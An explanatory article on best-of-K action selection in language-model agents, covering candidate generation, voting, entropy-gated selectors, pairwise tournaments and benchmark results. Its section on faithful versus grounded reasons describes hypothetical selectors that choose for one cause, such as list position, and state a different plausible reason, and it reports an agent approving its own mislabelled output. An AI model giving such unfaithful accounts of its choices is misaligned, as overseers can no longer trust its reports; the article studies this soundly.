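# Best-of-K action selection by language-model agents: how one action is chosen, how accurate the choice is, and whether the stated reason can be trusted

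## What it means for an agent to choose among K candidate actions

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model work through a task by taking actions, such as shell commands, mouse clicks or web searches. After each action, the program shows the model the result and prompts it for the next action. Ordinarily, the model proposes a single action and the program carries it out. In best-of-K action selection, the model drafts K possible actions, a further model call compares them, and the program executes only the one picked. Researchers classify this method as test-time scaling, which means spending extra computation while a model works on a task instead of training the model further.

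Choosing among several candidate actions can help because language models produce their output partly at random. Given the same task and history, a model may propose a sensible command on one draw and a useless one on the next, and the same agent may fail a task on one run and complete it on another. If several draws include a good command, comparing them well can identify it.

### The agent loop with one step added

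Between the model and the environment sits the harness, ordinary software that passes the model's commands on and brings the output back. That output is the observation. The history is the task instruction plus every action and observation so far. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, write the history before step $t$ as

$h_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$

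where $o_0$ contains the task instruction, each $a$ is an action and each later $o$ is the observation that followed it. An ordinary agent draws one action from the model's distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$ and executes it. A best-of-K agent does this:

1. The generator, the model that proposes actions, draws K candidates $a_t^1, \dots, a_t^K$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. Together they form the candidate set.
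2. The selector, a model or a simple rule, reads the history and the candidate set and returns one candidate, $a_t^*$.
3. The harness executes $a_t^*$, and the environment produces the observation $o_t$.
4. The history becomes $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t^*, o_t)$. The program throws the other K − 1 candidates away, and the next round starts from the new history.

Many papers write N instead of K and call the selector a verifier, judge or critic. When the same model proposes the candidate actions and chooses among them, this is called self-selection.

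The generator draws each candidate independently, so the candidates may be nearly identical. In this basic form of the procedure, the selector must return one of the K candidates. It cannot write a better command or reject them all, so if every candidate is bad, the harness executes a bad one.

### One step of a terminal agent

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes several real turns from agents working in a terminal. In one, the agent has to repair a broken compiler for the programming language OCaml. By turn 70 the repair is in place and the basic test suite passes. The agent has also tried to compile a small test program of its own, but the terminal printed "not found" for the compiler, `./ocamlc`. The agent then checked the directory and saw that the file exists.

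The generator, Qwen3.6-35B, proposed eight commands at this point. Four of them show the range:

| Candidate | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | `ls -la ocamlc ocamlopt` | Lists the compiler files and their permissions |
| B | `./ocamlc -o /tmp/test_gc /tmp/test_gc.ml` | Repeats the compile that has just failed |
| C | `file ocamlc ocamlopt` | Reports what type of file each one is |
| D | `ls -la ocamlc && ./ocamlc -version` | Lists permissions, then tries the compiler's simplest call |

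Five of the original eight candidates were versions of B. The selector, a stronger model named Kimi-K3, picked D. Its short rationale was that the next step should be to find out why an existing file fails to run (permissions, a missing interpreter, a temporary fault) and that D does this by "giving the most diagnostic information in one step".

The harness ran D. The compiler call failed again, but the output showed that the file was executable, which ruled out a permissions problem. At turn 72 the agent successfully ran the compiler through a separate interpreter program, `./boot/ocamlrun`. The test program compiled and passed at turn 74, and the whole attempt succeeded. Bhandari and colleagues chose this turn as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often selection goes this well. It does show that there is seldom only one acceptable action. A and C would also have been reasonable, while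 B would have used a turn and taught the agent nothing.

### Choosing before execution, or among finished runs

The better-known way to use several samples is to have the agent attempt the whole task several times in separate copies of the environment, then have a judge pick the best result. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) compares this with choosing at each step, using GPT-4.1 and four candidates per choice on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web search and reading files. The ordinary agent answered 92 questions correctly (55.76%), compared with 97 (58.79%) when choosing at each step and 104 (63.03%) when choosing among whole runs. On the hardest level, choosing at each step scored higher than choosing among whole runs, 38.46% against 30.77%, but that level has 26 questions and the difference is two of them. Overall, these results give little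 support to the view that choosing at each step is the better use of computation.

Choosing an action before executing any of the candidates requires only one environment, and the rejected commands never run in it. This is mainly an advantage when actions change the environment. Looking up a fact changes nothing, so the agent can start afresh on a second attempt. But Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent on a user's laptop has that machine as its only sandbox, so it can't try eight actions in eight separate copies. Search methods that try an action, inspect the result and rewind need a way to restore the earlier state, which is impossible after sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup. Even a reversible mistake does damage. In an example from Kang and colleagues, installing the wrong package can obstruct every later step, although the same generator would have proposed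 something better on another draw.

The drawback is that the selector has to predict what a command will do from its text and the history alone. Kang and colleagues describe a task that required a web server on port 9090. One candidate would first kill every process whose command line contained "9090" or "main.go", and then launch the server. But the candidate's own command line contained both strings, so it could kill itself before it launched anything. Their selector, trained specifically for such comparisons, gave this command 7 points and gave 5 to one that built and launched the server directly. They recommend keeping human approval, restricted permissions and an isolated environment for sensitive or irreversible actions, regardless of the selector's choice.

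### Coverage, selection accuracy and task success

A best-of-K agent may fail because the generator proposed no acceptable action, because the selector didn't pick an acceptable one that was available, or because the task tolerates little error. Three quantities help distinguish these causes. Coverage is the probability that the candidate set contains at least one acceptable action. Selection accuracy is how often the selector picks an acceptable action when the set contains one. The task success rate is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes, which papers call Pass@1 when they average it over single runs.

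If coverage is $c$ and selection accuracy is $s$, the agent executes an acceptable action with probability $c \times s$ at each step. How this turns into task success depends on the task. The figures below are invented, and assume that steps are independent of one another:

| Kind of task | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Acceptable action at a step | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive step | 95% | 30% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
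| One decisive step | 30% | 95% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 50 steps, each of which must be acceptable | 98% | 98% | 96% | 13% |
| One step to get right, 20 harmless tries | 50% | 50% | 25% | 99.7% |

The agents on the two one-step tasks fail equally often but need different fixes. With 95% coverage, the good action is nearly always among the candidates, so only a better selector will help. With 30% coverage, even a perfect selector could not raise success above 30%, so the effort should go into generating more or better candidates. In the 50-step task, small errors compound, so the agent performs poorly even though its generator and selector are both excellent. In the forgiving task, a mediocre generator and a mediocre selector succeed almost every time, because the only thing lost in a failed try is time.

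Real terminal tasks mix these cases, so it is hard to infer coverage or selection accuracy from the success rate. Kang and colleagues kept the generator fixed at eight candidates per step and changed the selector. A 9-billion-parameter model that judged its own candidates completed 51.02% of runs. When the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose among the small model's candidates instead, success rose to 68.03%. This is indirect evidence that the small model had been proposing useful actions that it could not recognise. The researchers had no labels for which actions were right, so they could not measure coverage or selection accuracy directly.

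### Three texts that pass for "the reason"

Someone who audits the OCaml turn to learn why the agent ran D may find three texts in the records that look like an answer.

The generator may have written reasoning before it proposed D. That reasoning explains, at most, why D became a candidate. It cannot explain why the selector chose D over A, B or C, because the generator wrote it without knowing about them. In both terminal studies, the selector does not see this reasoning.

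The selector may also write an analysis before it chooses. In the prompt that Kang and colleagues use for comparing all candidates at once, the selector has to give a reason of up to 30 words and then a letter. A language model generates each piece of text based on what precedes it, so the analysis can influence the letter. But it may not, since the model may already favour D after reading the candidates and then write an analysis that supports D.

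Finally, the model writes a rationale for its pick. Bhandari and colleagues ask for the number of the chosen candidate first, then a sentence or two of rationale. A model that follows this order gives its choice before writing any of the rationale, so the rationale cannot have caused the choice, though it can still correctly report what did.

Kimi-K3 ran in a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before giving its formal answer. The short rationale in that answer may summarize the longer analysis or may have been written afresh. A builder who logs only the formal answer loses the longer analysis, which is the only one of the two texts that could have influenced the choice.

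*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) makes a related distinction between two standards for explanations. "Explanatory" faithfulness requires an explanation to reflect how the model reached its decision, and an explanation written afterwards can do this. "Causal" faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on the written reasoning, so the reasoning must come first.

### Faithful reasons and grounded reasons

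*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A selector's stated reason is faithful if it names what caused the choice.

A reason is grounded if its claims about the task and the state are true and support the action. Groundedness is separate from faithfulness. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for solving the task, since such an argument exists independently of how the model decided. A plausible reason is a rationalisation if something else caused the pick.

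Nobody knows what caused Kimi-K3 to pick D, so the examples in this table stipulate a cause for each imagined pick:

| | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The selector picks D because D investigates the failure instead of repeating it, and writes exactly that. | The selector picks B because it takes the error for a passing fault, and writes exactly that. The fault is still there. |
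| Not faithful | The selector picks D because D stands last in the list. It writes that D investigates the failure instead of repeating it. | The selector picks B because B is the longest command. It writes that somebody has just replaced the compiler file. Nobody has. |

Both entries in the "Grounded" column contain the same true sentence about D, but it is the reason for the choice in only one of them, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An intervention can separate the two cases, such as moving D to the top of the list and checking whether the selector still picks it. Even then the evidence is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied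 Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on various proxies for a decision process they cannot observe, and that their conclusions can differ between tasks and models.

The table also leaves out the possibility that D's merit and its place in the list both contributed to the pick. In that case, a reason that mentions only merit is partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so nearly all explanations would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

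Groundedness is easier to check because the facts lie outside the model, though checking can still take some expertise. For example, Kimi-K3 claimed that D would give the most diagnostic information, but `file`, the command in C, usually names the interpreter a script depends on. If the problem was a missing interpreter, as the eventual fix suggests, C might have revealed it sooner.

Whether a reason needs to be grounded or faithful depends on how the reader will use it. Someone deciding whether to approve a command needs a grounded reason and can ignore where it came from. Faithfulness matters when the reader wants to predict what the selector will choose later, from different candidates in a different order.

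Neither property guarantees a good pick. In one case that Kang and colleagues report, the selector chose the right repair for a failing test configuration but wrongly described another candidate's setting as invalid. All 16 tests then passed. Bhandari and colleagues report the opposite case, in a task to merge user records from three sources. The report had to label its values `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`, but Kimi-K3 picked a script that used `a`, `b` and `c`. Its stated reason was that this candidate ran its script immediately, while most of the others only wrote theirs. This was true but didn't address the labels. The agent later checked the report against its own wrong labels and found no errors, so the selector approved the finished work three turns after the pick, and the task failed.

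## Producing the candidates and deciding when to compare them

A selector can pick a good action only if the candidate set contains one, so a builder first has to decide where the candidates will come from. The builder also has to decide when to compare them, because at many steps all K candidates are the same and comparing them would waste money.

### Where the candidates come from

The candidates usually come from repeated sampling, in which the program sends the same history to the same model K times. Each command is built one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, the program raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next command starts with `ls` with probability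 80% and with `file` with probability 20%. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, temperature 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and temperature 2 changes them to 67% and 33%.

Near temperature zero, the K candidates are almost identical. A high temperature makes them more varied but also admits more tokens that the model rightly assigned a low probability, so each candidate may get worse. Bhandari and colleagues used temperature 1 and a "top-p" of 0.95, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

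Candidates can also come from several models, which tend to make different mistakes. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* tested this with whole runs on GAIA. With four GPT-4.1 runs, at least one was correct on 69.14% of the questions. With one run each from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 74.55%, even though GPT-4.1 was the best of the four models overall. On the hardest level, the share rose from 34.62% to 50%. But Claude 3.7 alone scored 42.31% on that level, against 26.92% for GPT-4.1, so much of that gain may come from adding a model that is better at hard questions.

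Instructing a model to write diverse proposals can lower an agent's success rate. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, a study of coding agents, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) told the model MiniMax-M2.7 that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, success fell from 75.5% to 70.2% with three proposals and 69.2% with five. Ordinary repeated sampling with a selector at every step gave 76.2% and 76.0%. The instruction changed how the agent worked, especially in the early phase when it normally moves from exploring the code to fixing it. Builders who want variety are therefore probably better off not changing the generator's instructions.

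Sometimes the environment supplies the options. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tests a web agent with eight tools, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, and a click has to name a numbered element on the current page. A program could skip the generator and list every clickable element, every tool on a fixed menu or every offer in a shop. The list would then include an acceptable option whenever one exists, so success at that step would depend entirely on the selector. This works for short lists, but WebShop, a simulated shop for testing agents, has 1.18 million products, so the selector first needs a shortlist, which the generator usually draws up.

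### How coverage grows with K

Let $p$ be the probability that a single candidate is acceptable. If the candidates are independent, all K of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so coverage is

$c = 1 - (1-p)^K$

If each candidate independently has a probability $p = 0.3$ of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 30% with one candidate, $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, with four, and $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%, with eight. Going from one candidate to four adds 46 percentage points, while going from four to eight adds only 18.

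Real candidate sets fall short of this, because $p$ is not the same everywhere. Repeated draws in one state are independent, and the formula is correct for that state's own $p$. But a model that is confused about a task gives poor candidates again and again, while in an easy state nearly every draw is good and the extra ones are superfluous. Across many states the successes therefore cluster. The columns below have the same average $p$ of 30%:

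| K | 30% in every state | 55% in half the states, 5% in the others | 100% in three states out of ten, 0% in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% | 30% |
| 8 | 94% | 67% | 30% |

The shortfall can be large when the candidates are whole runs. A single GPT-4.1 run answered 55.76% of the GAIA questions correctly, so the formula predicts that at least one of four runs would be correct on 96% of them. The observed figure was 69.14%. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, one MiniMax-M2.7 run solved 75.47% of the tasks. The formula predicts 98.5% for three runs, but the observed figure was 82.20%.

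Sampled single actions are often alike too. When Lee and colleagues drew ten candidates at each step of a set of web tasks, all ten were the same at about 40% of the steps, so the other nine added no alternatives there.

### Duplicates, votes and token probabilities

Near-identical candidates fill up the selector's prompt and give it nothing to compare. A cheap filter measures how many tokens two commands share. If $S(a)$ is the set of tokens in action $a$, the Jaccard similarity of $a$ and $b$ is

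$J(a,b) = \frac{|S(a) \cap S(b)|}{|S(a) \cup S(b)|}$

Zou and colleagues used this similarity measure when they prepared training data for a selector, and discarded any candidate with a similarity of 0.8 or more to one they had already kept. But shared text is a rough guide to what a command does. With whole words as tokens, `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` have a similarity of only 0.33, although they do the same thing. Two commands of ten distinct words each that differ only in a port number have a similarity of 0.82, so the filter drops one of them, possibly the one with the right port.

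Discarding duplicates also removes the record of how often the generator proposed each action. Majority voting uses this record and needs no selector model. The program counts identical candidates and executes the most frequent one. This suits questions with a single right answer, because correct attempts agree while incorrect ones tend to differ.

Shell commands are different, since many of them may be equally good. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, found that five sampled Bash commands had no single majority action 86% of the time. If three candidates are different ways of doing the right thing and two are the same mistake, choosing the most common command selects the mistake.

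Merging equivalent actions before counting votes helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues had a language model group candidates with the same intent, such as the answers "N/A" and "Not found", and told it to keep candidates separate when in doubt. On GoBrowse, a set of fairly easy web tasks, merging raised the success rate of voting with eight candidates from 83.3% to 84.5%. With 16 candidates, voting succeeded on only 82.1% of the tasks even with merging, compared with 83.3% for an agent that proposed a single action.

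Voting can also fail when the action the generator proposes most often is a bad one. In the OCaml example, five of the eight candidates were versions of the compile command that had just failed. If the program had merged these five, a version of the failed command would have won the vote.

Wang and colleagues replaced the count with a score that each candidate can earn on its own. Their method, soft self-consistency, looks at the probability that the model gave to each token $y_i$ of a command $y$, given the task $x$ and the tokens before it:

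$\text{score}(y) = f\big(P(y_1 \mid x), \dots, P(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\big)$

Here $f$ is the mean, the minimum or the product, whichever does best on a set of practice tasks. A command whose three tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.73 by the mean, 0.5 by the minimum and 0.36 by the product. The program executes the command with the highest score, so no two candidates need to match.

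With ten samples from CodeLlama-34B, success on WebShop rose from 18.0% under voting to 24.6%, though the test used only 50 shopping requests. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, success rose from 20.5% to 25.2%. On Bash commands it rose from 28.7% to 30.0%, less than the variation between repeated runs. A variant that drew one sample at a time and stopped when the scores added up to a set threshold did nearly as well with five or six samples on average.

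This 2024 method was tested on models far weaker than today's. It needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold, although Wang and colleagues showed that a small open model can score a closed model's commands instead. A more serious limitation is that a high score means only that the command was typical for the model. Lee and colleagues tried DeepConf, a more recent method that uses token probabilities to filter and weight votes. It barely improved on plain voting in one set of web tasks (43.8% against 43.2%). In another, its best result was 24.7%, while the agent reached 27.4% when a selector read the candidates and chose one.

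### Calling the selector only when the votes are split

Calling a selector at every step, as Bhandari and colleagues and Kang and colleagues do, adds a model call even where the candidates agree, and substantially increases the number of tokens. A gate is a rule that decides at each step whether to make that call. The gate of Lee and colleagues, which they call CATTS, works from the votes:

1. The generator draws K candidates.
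2. The program merges equivalent candidates and gives each distinct action $a$ its share of the votes, $p(a) = n(a)/K$, where $n(a)$ is the number of candidates in its group.
3. The program measures how divided the votes are. One measure is the entropy, $H = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$, which is zero when all candidates agree and grows as the votes spread out. The other is the margin $\Delta$, the share of the leading action minus the share of the runner-up.
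4. If the entropy (or, in the other version, $1 - \Delta$) is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, the program executes the leading action.
5. Otherwise it shows the selector one representative of each group and executes the selector's pick.

With five candidates and a margin threshold of 0.5, the rule works out like this:

| Votes | Entropy | 1 − margin | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 | Executes the leading action |
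| 4–1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | Executes the leading action |
| 3–1–1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | Calls the selector |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 0.8 | Calls the selector |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.61 | 1 | Calls the selector |

Entropy and margin can rank votes differently. A 3–1–1 vote is more divided than a 3–2 vote by entropy but less divided by margin. In the OCaml example, the merged vote would have been 5–1–1–1, with a margin of 0.5 and an entropy of 1.07. A margin gate with a threshold of 0.5 would have let the agent repeat the failed compile, while an entropy gate at any threshold Lee and colleagues tried (0.2 to 0.8) would have called the selector.

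They tested CATTS with gpt-oss-120b as both generator and selector, so this is self-selection. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which usually take 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks the result. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, takes 17 steps on average, and relies on a language model to judge success. With K = 5, the results and the tokens per task were:

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
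|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, no choice | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Selector at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS, entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS, margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

On Online-Mind2Web, voting lowered the success rate, and adding votes lowered it further, to 15.1% with 20 candidates. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes split among actions that differ only in wording, though their merging step should have prevented most of that.

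CATTS beat both alternatives on both benchmarks. It drew five candidates at every step and called the selector at roughly 40% to 60% of steps, so it used more than four times as many tokens as the plain agent on WebArena-Lite and more than five times as many on Online-Mind2Web. On WebArena-Lite it still used fewer tokens than majority voting, which never calls a selector, presumably because CATTS's runs were shorter.

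The CATTS rows somewhat overstate the method's performance because they show the threshold that did best on the test tasks themselves. The average success rate across thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, still higher than the alternatives. Chance also affects the results. With five votes, margin thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 should be the same rule, since both let only 5–0 and 4–1 votes through, yet their success rates were 45.5% and 47.9%.

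Lee and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.5 for builders who have no data. In their simulations, a threshold chosen on a tenth of the tasks scored one to two points lower than the best threshold. On WebArena-Lite, gating also did better than using a selector at every step when they tried other generators. Success rose from 35.8% to 40.6% with Qwen3.5-122B and from 43.2% to 44.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

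### When the selector overrules a strong majority

Calling the selector less often can give better results because the selector can reject a correct majority. In one WebArena-Lite task, the agent had to find "Meat Substitutes" in an online grocery shop. Nine of the ten candidates were to scroll down, which was right because the category was further down the page. The selector picked the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the task failed.

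Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in 495 runs with a selector at every step. They counted an override whenever the selector rejected an action that led by more than 0.7. Runs without any override succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 36.6% for runs with exactly one and 29.6% for runs with two or more. The overrides may not have caused the failures, because difficult tasks tend to take more steps, which gives the selector more chances to overrule the majority and the agent more chances to fail for other reasons. The comparison of methods is better evidence because the researchers changed the rule and success went up.

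The selector may not have seen the vote counts. Lee and colleagues include them in their formula for the selector, but the prompt they print contains only the task, the earlier actions, the page and the candidates. If the counts were missing, the selector's input didn't show when it was choosing a candidate with one vote over a candidate with nine. A builder could test whether adding the counts reduces harmful overrides, though the selector might then simply follow the majority.

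### A gate that acts before the alternatives exist

A vote-based gate requires generating K candidates before it can be applied. Zou and colleagues apply their gate after the first candidate. The generator proposes one action, and a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scores it. If the score is high enough, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the generator draws alternatives, the small model scores these too, and the agent executes the one with the highest score.

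To train the small model, the researchers took 500 successful runs by stronger agents and used weak and strong models to sample several alternative actions at each step. They executed each alternative from the same state. GPT-5.6 was given the results and wrote predictions, criteria and scores for the alternatives. The small model learned to produce the same judgements from only the history and the action. The training set had 30,000 labelled actions.

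The table gives success on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with cost relative to the plain agent. Every method that compares candidates used three of them:

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, no choice | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Self-selection at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B as selector at every step | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
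| SWE-Verifier | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |
| Self-selection among whole runs | 75.85% | 3.50 | 74.30% | 4.19 |

SWE-Verifier drew alternatives at only 3.43% of the steps with MiniMax and 3.59% with DeepSeek, or between one and two steps per task. The saving is clear, even though the cost figures treat the small model as free to run, but the gain in success is less certain. With MiniMax, the gain was about nine tasks out of 500, while the plain agent's results varied by 1.4 points between runs, and the researchers had tuned the threshold on a subset of the same tasks. The DeepSeek result is a better test because the researchers trained on none of DeepSeek's actions and did not tune the threshold for it.

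A simpler version of the small model, trained to give a score without written criteria, drew alternatives at only 0.45% of the steps, about once in every five tasks, and MiniMax still reached 76.93%. Either those rare steps were decisive or a good part of the improvement is luck.

The same version did worse as it intervened more often. On 202 tasks with variable outcomes, success was 72.28% when it intervened at 0.47% of steps and 67.16% when it chose at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that its training caused the decline. It was trained on clearly different actions, after the filter had removed near-duplicates, but in use it had to rank candidates from a single generator that might differ only slightly. Success was 73.27% when the small model served only as the gate and MiniMax itself selected the action, against 71.95% when the small model did both. That difference is well within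 the noise, but splitting the work this way makes sense, since noticing a doubtful action may be easier than ranking three similar ones.

### Choosing at each step or among whole runs

Three studies compared choosing among whole runs with choosing at each step on the same tasks, and neither method was consistently better. On GAIA, choosing among whole runs did better, both when the judge compared the options side by side and when it scored each one separately. With separate scores, *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* reports 59.39% for whole runs and 56.36% for choosing at each step. Zou and colleagues found that whole runs did better with DeepSeek, but with MiniMax the better method depended on the selector used at each step. When MiniMax chose among three of its own whole runs, it gained less than half a percentage point over the plain agent, while a perfect judge of the same runs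 would have reached 82.20%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, made the broadest comparison. They used three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes as generators, the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro as selector, and three options per choice. Each cell gives the score for choosing at each step, then for choosing among whole runs:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
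| BrowseComp | Web search | 36.9 / 38.3 | 37.5 / 41.5 | 44.2 / 46.0 |
| DeepSearchQA | Web search | 63.8 / 68.5 | 69.1 / 72.2 | 72.0 / 74.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminal | 27.7 / 24.7 | 31.5 / 32.6 | 44.9 / 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 33.1 / 33.3 | 35.8 / 38.3 | 42.8 / 43.5 |
| Doc2Repo | Building software from scratch | 33.4 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 32.5 | 43.7 / 43.7 |
| NL2Repo | Building software from scratch | 15.6 / 10.0 | 17.3 / 16.4 | 24.5 / 22.3 |
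| Average | | 35.1 / 33.7 | 38.9 / 38.9 | 45.4 / 45.6 |

The averages are almost equal, but the better method depended on the task. Choosing among whole runs won every comparison on web search, while choosing at each step won or drew every comparison on building software from scratch, in one case by almost ten points. A likely explanation is that a search can fail because of one bad line of inquiry, and a fresh run can try another. Building a large program takes many decisions, and the two building benchmarks give credit for the share of tests passed, so better decisions can raise the score even if the program is never finished. This also fits the GAIA result, since GAIA depends heavily on web search.

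Sun and colleagues used both methods as baselines for a third, in which a specially trained model evaluates the single action that the agent proposes and, if it judges the action unproductive, replaces both the action and the reasoning behind it. The averages were 41.8, 44.1 and 48.8, higher than with either form of selection. The researchers also tried having the agent sample again whenever the trained model judged an action unproductive. With the 35B agent, this raised the score on Terminal-Bench from 37.1 to 40.4, but the score stayed at 42.8 on Doc2Repo and fell from 40.9 to 36.2 on BrowseComp. With replacements from the trained model, the three scores were 48.3, 48.9 and 48.1. When an agent has misinterpreted its task, a second sample often contains the same error, and a selector cannot correct an error that all the candidates share.

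## Procedures for picking one candidate

When the candidates differ, the builder needs a procedure for choosing one. A language model can compare all K at once, score each one alone, or compare them two at a time. A model trained on finished runs can instead estimate how likely each action is to lead to success. These procedures differ greatly in how much computation they need, but so far the choice of model has mattered more than the choice of procedure.

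### Listwise, pointwise and pairwise selection

Kang and colleagues wrote a prompt for each of the three formats. Every prompt contains the task, the commands already executed, the current terminal output and guidance on what makes a good action. For instance, the model should penalise repeated commands that have changed nothing and reject a claim that the task is finished when work remains.

In listwise selection, the prompt contains all the candidates, shuffled and labelled with letters. The model returns a short reason and one letter, so choosing among eight candidates takes one call. The model has every alternative in its context, but it has to compare eight commands in one brief answer.

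In pointwise selection, each prompt contains only one candidate. The model writes a reason, predicts the next state in up to 40 words and gives a score from 0 to 10. Eight candidates need eight calls, which can run at the same time, and the program executes the candidate with the highest score. This is difficult because the model has to score very different actions on one scale without seeing them side by side. Kang and colleagues try to make the scores consistent by describing the scale's levels. A destructive command gets 0, useful progress that leaves substantial work or uncertainty gets 5 or 6, and a clearly correct and decisive action gets 10. A needlessly repeated test or restart gets at most 3.

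In pairwise selection, the prompt contains two candidates. The model names the unresolved requirement that most separates them, cites evidence from the history, predicts the effect and main risk of each command, and explains why one is better. It then scores each from 1 to 10 and names a winner or declares a tie. Comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$ calls, or 28 for eight candidates. Each judgement is simpler than a listwise one, but the program has to combine many verdicts into one choice.

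### Ranking four candidates from six comparisons

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to count wins. Kang and colleagues instead use a margin-weighted win rate, in which a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. If a comparison $e$ gives its two candidates the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, its weight is

$w_e = \max\left(\frac{|s_A - s_B|}{9},\ 0.1\right)$

and the final score of candidate $i$ is

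$q_i = \frac{W_i + T_i/2}{W_i + T_i + L_i}$

Here $W_i$, $T_i$ and $L_i$ are the total weights of the comparisons that the candidate won, tied and lost, and a tie counts as half a win. The 9 in the first formula is the largest possible difference between two scores.

The four commands from the OCaml example can show how this works. A lists the compiler files, B repeats the failed compile, C reports the file types, and D lists permissions and tries the compiler's simplest call. The scores below are invented:

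| Pair | Scores | Winner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6–2 | A | 0.44 |
| A and C | 6–5 | A | 0.11 |
| A and D | 4–8 | D | 0.44 |
| B and C | 2–7 | C | 0.56 |
| B and D | 2–8 | D | 0.67 |
| C and D | 7–6 | C | 0.11 |

A, C and D each have two wins, so counting wins leaves them tied. The verdicts form a cycle, since A beats C, C beats D and D beats A. This can happen because the model judges each pair separately. The program uses the weights to break the tie. D's wins have a total weight of 1.11 and its one loss has a weight of 0.11, so its score is 1.11 / 1.22, or 0.91. C scores 0.86, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0, so the program executes D.

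The program merges identical commands before the comparisons, and it discards any response whose winner contradicts its scores. Weighting by margin helps only if verdicts with large margins tend to be right. If the model wrongly scores a pair 9–2, that mistake outweighs several narrow but correct verdicts.

### Tournaments

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of K, from 28 for eight candidates to 190 for twenty. A knockout tournament would need only K − 1 comparisons, but one wrong verdict could eliminate the best candidate. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, propose a compromise that concentrates the comparisons on the strongest candidates:

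1. The program arranges the candidates in a random circle, and the model compares each one with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, so a preference for either position tends to cancel out.
2. The $k$ candidates with the best average results become pivots.
3. The model compares each remaining candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with one another.
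4. The program adds up each candidate's results from both stages, divides by its number of comparisons and picks the candidate with the highest average.

This tournament takes $K + k(K-k) + k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. With twenty candidates and four pivots, that is 90, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair. With eight candidates and four pivots, the formula gives 30, more than the 28 possible pairs, because some pairs are compared in both stages. Kang and colleagues use the same tournament but skip the repeats, which leaves 22 to 25 comparisons.

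At K = 8, the tournament saves at most six of the 28 calls. It can also take longer, because the second stage cannot start until the first has finished, whereas all 28 comparisons could run at once. The method is therefore more useful for large candidate sets than for the sets of three to eight that most studies of action selection use.

### Scores from token probabilities

When a model writes a score, it also gives some probability to the other scores it could have written. Ordinary judging keeps only the score that appears in the text. Kwok and colleagues use the whole distribution and take the expected score:

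$R = \sum_{g=1}^{G} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$

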